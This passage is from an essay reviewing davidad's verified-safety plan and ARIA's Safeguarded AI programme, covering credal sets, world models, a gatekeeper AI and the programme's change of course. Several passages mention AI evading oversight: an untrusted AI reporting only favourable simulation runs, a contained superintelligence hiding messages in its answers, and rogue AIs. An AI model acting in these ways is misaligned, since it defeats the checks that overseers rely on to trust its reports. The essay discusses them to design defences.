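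The policy has to be checkable as well. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a network with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. Davidad wants the AI that searches for a policy to produce a much smaller policy network, with an argument that it meets the specification, so nobody has to verify the searching AI itself. It is unclear whether a network small enough to check can also be capable enough to be useful.

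The theory of learning with credal sets is still far from handling problems of this size. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed credal set, and in every round an adversary chooses a distribution from it. The agent doesn't know these sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses about which set belongs to which arm.

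Suppose the first arm pays a dollar with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The first arm guarantees more, an average of at least 40 cents a round, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is $400. An agent that earns $380 on average over those rounds has a regret of $20. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper bound on its regret. Some special cases also have a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat.

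In this bandit setting, pulling an arm doesn't change the situation in the next round, whereas a world model has to predict the effects of actions. A regret bound also allows the agent to lose reward while it learns, but Davidad's plan requires a proof before the policy is deployed.

A small working example would help to settle some of this. When Kolly and Segerie wrote their post, they knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation and couldn't tell how to train a policy on one. Their roadmap scheduled a toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario" for the third quarter of 2023, followed by a model of smart electricity grids. When Segerie reviewed the post about two years later, neither existed. Segerie argued that if the game was simple to build, somebody should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, that was worth knowing. The lack of prototypes was Segerie's main reason for not recommending "safe by design"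 research more strongly to policymakers. The reviewer who raised the robot factory also wanted prototypes, but expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early.

The "Super Mario" demonstration could take more than one form. It could be a game whose enemies can move in any way within stated limits, with a proof that Mario dies with probability at most 1 percent. This would test the computation. But unless the search also looked for harmful policies that could pass the check, it would not be the toy example that davidad had agreed should be possible, where the only policies that pass do a milder kind of optimisation. According to a later comment on Kolly and Segerie's post, ARIA, a British research funding agency, has invited prototypes of the full workflow in settings such as Atari games.

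### Who could check the model

Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence, the series of posts that sets out the theory. That would be a serious obstacle for an international project with many expert reviewers. But the claim may overstate the problem, because davidad mostly needs plain credal sets, and you can explain a range of probabilities to an epidemiologist in a few minutes. The meta-ontology, the common framework for writing and combining models, looks harder because davidad wants it to unify several kinds of differential equations, Markov chains and probabilistic logic programs, among other things.

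Kolly and Segerie answer that software can hide the mathematics. They mention AlgebraicJulia, which tries to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians. Engineers already calculate the stresses in a bridge without following the proofs behind the program, but they have to know what their inputs mean. An epidemiologist might enter a range for an infection rate, meaning that the rate may change from day to day, while the software treats it as one fixed unknown number. The epidemiologist would then have approved a model that leaves out possibilities they meant to include.

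Davidad wants people to build the model through small edits, each of which one expert in the relevant field can fully understand. In his 2022 draft, he raised the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. In reply, he pointed to code review and hoped that the best formal descriptions would be very compact and that AI assistants would help. He warned that reading an assistant's output can't replace understanding the formula, because language models are often untruthful. Small edits should make mistakes within a field easier to find. They help less with gaps between fields, such as a drug's effect on a river, which may not be any particular reviewer's job to check. Programmers also find many bugs by running their code, but nobody can test a model of a global catastrophe against a real one.

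The objection about labour has weakened the most. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but thought modelling and specification were harder, and so expected major help with verifying significant AI threats only from superintelligence, if at all. In early 2025, Ammann pointed to automated provers whose success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Engineers had already fully verified some software, such as the operating system kernel seL4, but this took a lot of labour. Ammann thought that automating the work could transform cybersecurity.

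These proofs are about software, and they describe the code itself, which is exactly defined. Even so, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory doesn't show that its answers are correct. For a storm or a living cell, somebody first has to choose a formal description, and only measurements can show whether it is a good one. An AI may soon draft a thousand models of the electricity grid overnight, but grid operators will still need weather records to know whether the hourly chance of a storm is below 5 percent.

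## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme did with the idea

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop davidad's plan, with davidad as its first director. Its researchers have produced new mathematics, a little software and some models of supply chains. None of them seems to have published a set-valued model of a real system together with a policy verified against it.

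### What the 2024 thesis kept

Davidad set out the programme in his 2024 thesis. He wanted people and AIs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Human teams must audit the gatekeeper's models because every proof depends on those models.

Davidad did not want programmers to decide in advance what kinds of things the world contains, so he asked for a meta-ontology, a common framework for many kinds of model. It had to cover neural networks as well as scientific models, and to express both Bayesian uncertainty (ordinary probabilities) and Knightian uncertainty.

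His example of a specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have cut a hospital's power anyway, the outage doesn't count as harm by the AI.

An appendix lists open questions, including one headed "epistemic conservatism". Davidad points out several ways to be more cautious than a deterministic model allows: giving probabilities, listing possibilities without probabilities, and accepting that a process may never deliver a result. Probabilities can't replace the other two. The monad that Mio and colleagues studied combines all three, as does Kosoy and Appel's version, which they called "homogeneous ultracontributions". Davidad asks whether one definition could cover both versions and also handle continuous systems. The infra-Bayesian part of his 2022 hypothesis became a research question for the programme.

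Participants at a workshop in December 2023 raised another difficulty. The combined monad is not commutative, so the order of two steps can change the answer even when neither step affects the other.

Suppose a substation has one of two kinds of relay, and nobody recorded which. One kind fails in ice storms and the other in wind storms, and the next storm is equally likely to bring ice or wind. The chance of failure is 50 percent whichever relay it is. A model that picks the relay first and the storm second gives this answer. If the storm comes first, the chaining rule allows a different relay for each kind of storm, so the chance of failure ranges from 0 to 100 percent. That range is far too wide, because the relay was installed years ago and doesn't depend on the storm. The monad laws let teams regroup the steps but not reorder them, so the teams building a large world model would have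 to agree on an order for everything in it.

### Giving each unknown a name

The workshop participants suggested fixing this with variable names. In *Compositional imprecise probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) give each Knightian choice a name. Let A be the set of named yes-or-no choices in a model, 2^A the set of ways to settle them, and D(X) the set of probability distributions over the outcomes X. The model is a function from 2^A to D(X), so it gives one ordinary distribution for each way of settling the choices. In the substation example, the relay has a single name, so it stays the same in ice and in wind, and the chance of failure is 50 percent in either order.

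Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining parts in this way never gives wider bounds than the older monad and can give tighter ones. They also prove that any further rule for treating two programs as equal would either equate different credal sets or stop programs from being combined freely. The tighter bounds matter most for the hypothesis. They come from tracking which unknowns are the same, and require no further knowledge about relays.

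Sam Staton leads one of the theory projects that ARIA funded, and Jack Liell-Cock is on the team. ARIA's *TA1.1 R&D Creators* lists imprecise probability as part of their work. But the paper dates from May 2024, when the programme had barely started, so it may not have resulted from ARIA's funding.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, turn the theory into a small working programming language. A program mixes ordinary coin flips, whose probability the programmer states, with Knightian ones. The compiler converts the program into a graph of yes-or-no questions, leaves the probability of each Knightian flip blank, and adds up the probabilities of the paths to each outcome. With k blanks, one of the 2^k ways of filling them with 0 or 1 always gives the worst case, so a computer can try them all if k is small.

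The language has two shortcuts for larger programs. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper value through the calculation in one pass, which gives bounds that are always valid but sometimes loose. Gradient descent adjusts the blanks step by step in whichever direction makes the result worse.

In the simplest example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot arrives with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. In a harder version, the robot crosses a road and may also stand still or go backwards. It scores 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for ending where it began.

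Liell-Cock and Staton report that gradient descent finds a worst expected score of 4.5, but the dynamics printed with the example allow a lower one. Under those dynamics, the robot can go forward with probability 0.5 on each move and otherwise stand still. It then reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and stops in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of −2.5. The 4.5 may come from a different version of the dynamics. In any case, gradient descent can't provide a guarantee, because there may be a worse case than the one it finds. Interval arithmetic or trying every combination would be safer.

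This is apparently the closest that anyone connected with the programme has come in print to checking behaviour against a credal set, but it still falls some way short. The robot does not choose its actions, so there is no policy to accept or reject, and nobody measured a real robot to get the ranges.

Other theory teams worked on combining proofs. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one team might prove that its part of the grid is stable as long as a neighbouring region draws less than 100 megawatts, and another might prove that the neighbour always draws less than that. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project, wrote an April 2026 paper on using this kind of reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, such as the energy of a pendulum with friction. If stability proofs can be combined, nobody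 has to analyse the whole grid at once. But proving that a system is stable doesn't prove that it has a low probability of causing harm.

Kosoy's team received funding to work on regret bounds and on learning from partly specified hypotheses. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed this project and several others as "Closed" without giving a reason. The project may have reached the end of its term.

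### From the world to a supply chain

In 2022, davidad wanted a model good enough to end the acute risk period, but in the programme thesis he asked only for models of the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. A model for a grid controller has to cover demand, generators and weather, but it can leave out virology. Davidad still wanted the models to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand in a grid model, but people could use one part before the rest were finished.

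He also set criteria for the first applications. The domain had to be "known in principle", meaning scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it well enough. It also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning small errors about the starting state don't overwhelm the forecast. The difficulty should come mostly from the number of parts in the system. Ideally, the problem would come in several sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current methods, to show where the approach stops working.

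These rules are sensible for a first project, but they leave out the cases that worried the critics most. For example, there is no agreed theory of how a conversation changes somebody's mind. Davidad also wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm arising within the modelled system. A failure would be more informative than a success, which would mainly show that experts can formalise science they already have. If experts cannot model a warehouse network, the larger model looks hopeless. Davidad does not seem to have applied the criteria strictly, since his list of possible applications includes weather prediction and long-term research planning.

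In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), davidad, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues rank world models by level. At the lowest level, the assumptions about the world are only implicit in an AI's training data and design. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, so that it leaves out nothing those laws allow. The programme aimed for levels 2 to 4, and its planned tools ranged from AIs that guess models from data to assistants for scientists writing their own. A model of a supply chain would probably fall short of level 4 even after a careful audit, because its assumptions about late deliveries would not be derived from physics. Davidad and his co-authors doubted that people could write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand.

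Davidad also relaxed the standard of proof. In version 1.1 of the thesis, he accepted some estimates that are correct only asymptotically, which means they approach the right answer as the computation grows but may be far off when it stops. If the true chance of an outage is 1 in 2,000, a simulation of 1,000 runs has about a 61 percent chance of containing no outages, which would make the estimate zero. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of the error for simple sampling like this, but an estimate from a trained network may come without such a calculation. Davidad therefore required an adversarial search for the worst way to resolve the unknowns. Because an untrusted AI could report only the runs that went well, he also wanted a checker to confirm that its random numbers came from a verifiable source.

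Proved bounds remained the most demanding option. One way to get them is a supermartingale certificate, which Mirco Giacobbe studies in another funded project at the University of Birmingham. The certificate gives every state of the grid a number that is never negative and is at least 1 during a blackout. Suppose that, under every distribution in the credal set, the number's average an hour later is never higher than its current value. If the grid starts at 0.05, the probability that it ever has a blackout is then at most 5 percent. Finding suitable numbers can be very hard, though checking them is easier, so davidad wanted AIs to do the search.

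The application featured on ARIA's programme page is getting medicines to patients. A team led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, looked for places where verified AI would be useful, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA does not mention a credal set or a verified policy in its account of the work.

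This project fits davidad's criteria well, since people know how a drug gets from a factory to a hospital. The number of interviews also suggests that a world model needs a lot of information that reviewers won't find in scientific papers. If one industry requires 80 interviews before anyone can verify a policy, davidad's comparison with the cost of the Large Hadron Collider looks optimistic, unless AIs can conduct most of the interviews.

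### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, which would train AIs to write world models, find proofs and produce policies that a checker could verify. It dropped the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The money went to modelling and proof tools instead.

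ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on applications in cyber-physical systems, such as power grids and supply chains, but let the first-phase projects finish. According to ARIA, fast AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme turned to cybersecurity, where the need seemed most urgent. In 2026 Nora Ammann succeeded davidad as director, and he became a technical adviser.

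Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* that the programme also changed direction because countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI. Davidad's original case relied on such an agreement. In 2024 he had argued that rivals could rationally wait for safe designs if the research took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. In his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said this reasoning no longer held because of China's effort to make its own advanced chips.

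None of this tests the scientific sufficiency hypothesis. A good world model could be feasible even if governments never agree to use it. Faster AI progress leaves less time to build the model, but it also makes the modelling work easier. HASH gives a similar account in its 2026 report on the programme, writing that the fine-tuning the £18 million would have paid for no longer seemed necessary for using the mathematical tools.

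But the changes removed the most informative planned test. Davidad had planned to train a controller for a complex system, prove bounds on its risk in simulation and show that it outperformed controllers without such proofs. A later phase would have deployed such a controller in a real organisation. In late 2025, his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This could be very useful, but we would learn little about world models from it, because the proof mostly has to cover code.

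### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann keeps much of the mathematical ambition. The programme still aims for a meta-ontology that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and specifications can still compare harm with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Ammann wants verification to cover deterministic and ordinary probabilistic systems first, and eventually others, including models with imprecise probabilities. Power grids, transport and medical devices remain later targets, to follow as the tools mature.

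The requirement that humans understand the model also remains, but the division of labour has changed. In 2022, davidad wanted an expert to fully understand every small edit. Ammann expects large groups of AI agents to write models and proofs, while a small human team audits the specifications and assumptions with tools to search for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

The aim has changed more for scientific modelling, which includes climate, epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics. The evidence in these fields is mixed and often leaves the causes uncertain, so Ammann suggests that modellers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. Presumably a checker would then look for contradictions, such as an epidemic model that assumes closed schools connected to an electricity model that assumes open ones. But consistent models can still be wrong, for example if both overestimate how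 much closing schools slows the disease. In these fields, the programme may now be aiming for less accuracy than the hypothesis requires.

Most of the work is still theoretical. Davidad told The Cognitive Revolution that in September 2026 the researchers would publish a theory of mathematical modelling hundreds of pages long. That month, ARIA still described a "dissertation-length" definition of the modelling languages as an intended output. Programmers have started on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many contributors build them, but davidad said no world-modelling tool was available to try yet. He expected useful ones by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. ARIA was also inviting further proposals for cybersecurity.

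### Davidad's later view

Davidad still holds the hypothesis. He thinks science already has roughly the right theories at the scale of human infrastructure, though not always in a form that computers can use. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could audit the formal versions. He expects any new physics to lie far beyond the energies and distances that matter to a power station. Like his earlier argument from the simplicity of scientific laws, this argument leaves out local details, such as what the station's operators will do.

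He would also require less of the model than he did in 2022. A contained superintelligence could work only on problems with exactly one right answer, so that it couldn't hide a message in its answer. One example is designing a mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs might qualify, so the specification would include perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, to leave only one. Davidad guesses that tasks like this account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

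Verification can also be limited to narrow questions. To protect people from an engineered virus, davidad would have an AI design factories that produce protective equipment and prove that the factories' robots can make nothing else. Nobody then has to prove which genetic sequences are dangerous, the problem Dickson considered so hard. The proof still needs a model of the factory, but not of the human body.

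Davidad's view of how much depends on this work has changed most. In 2022 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 70 percent, and by 2026 he put it below 5 percent, mainly because recent models seem to him wiser and better aligned than he had expected. He says his evidence for this is too informal to pass on to anyone else. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his optimism alongside the objection that today's models aren't really superhuman, so researchers have faced only the easy version of the problem.

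Davidad now expects rogue AIs and a larger number of aligned ones. He wants the aligned AIs to use the programme's tools to prove things to each other and cooperate on defence. A model of one factory or one power grid is already useful for that purpose.
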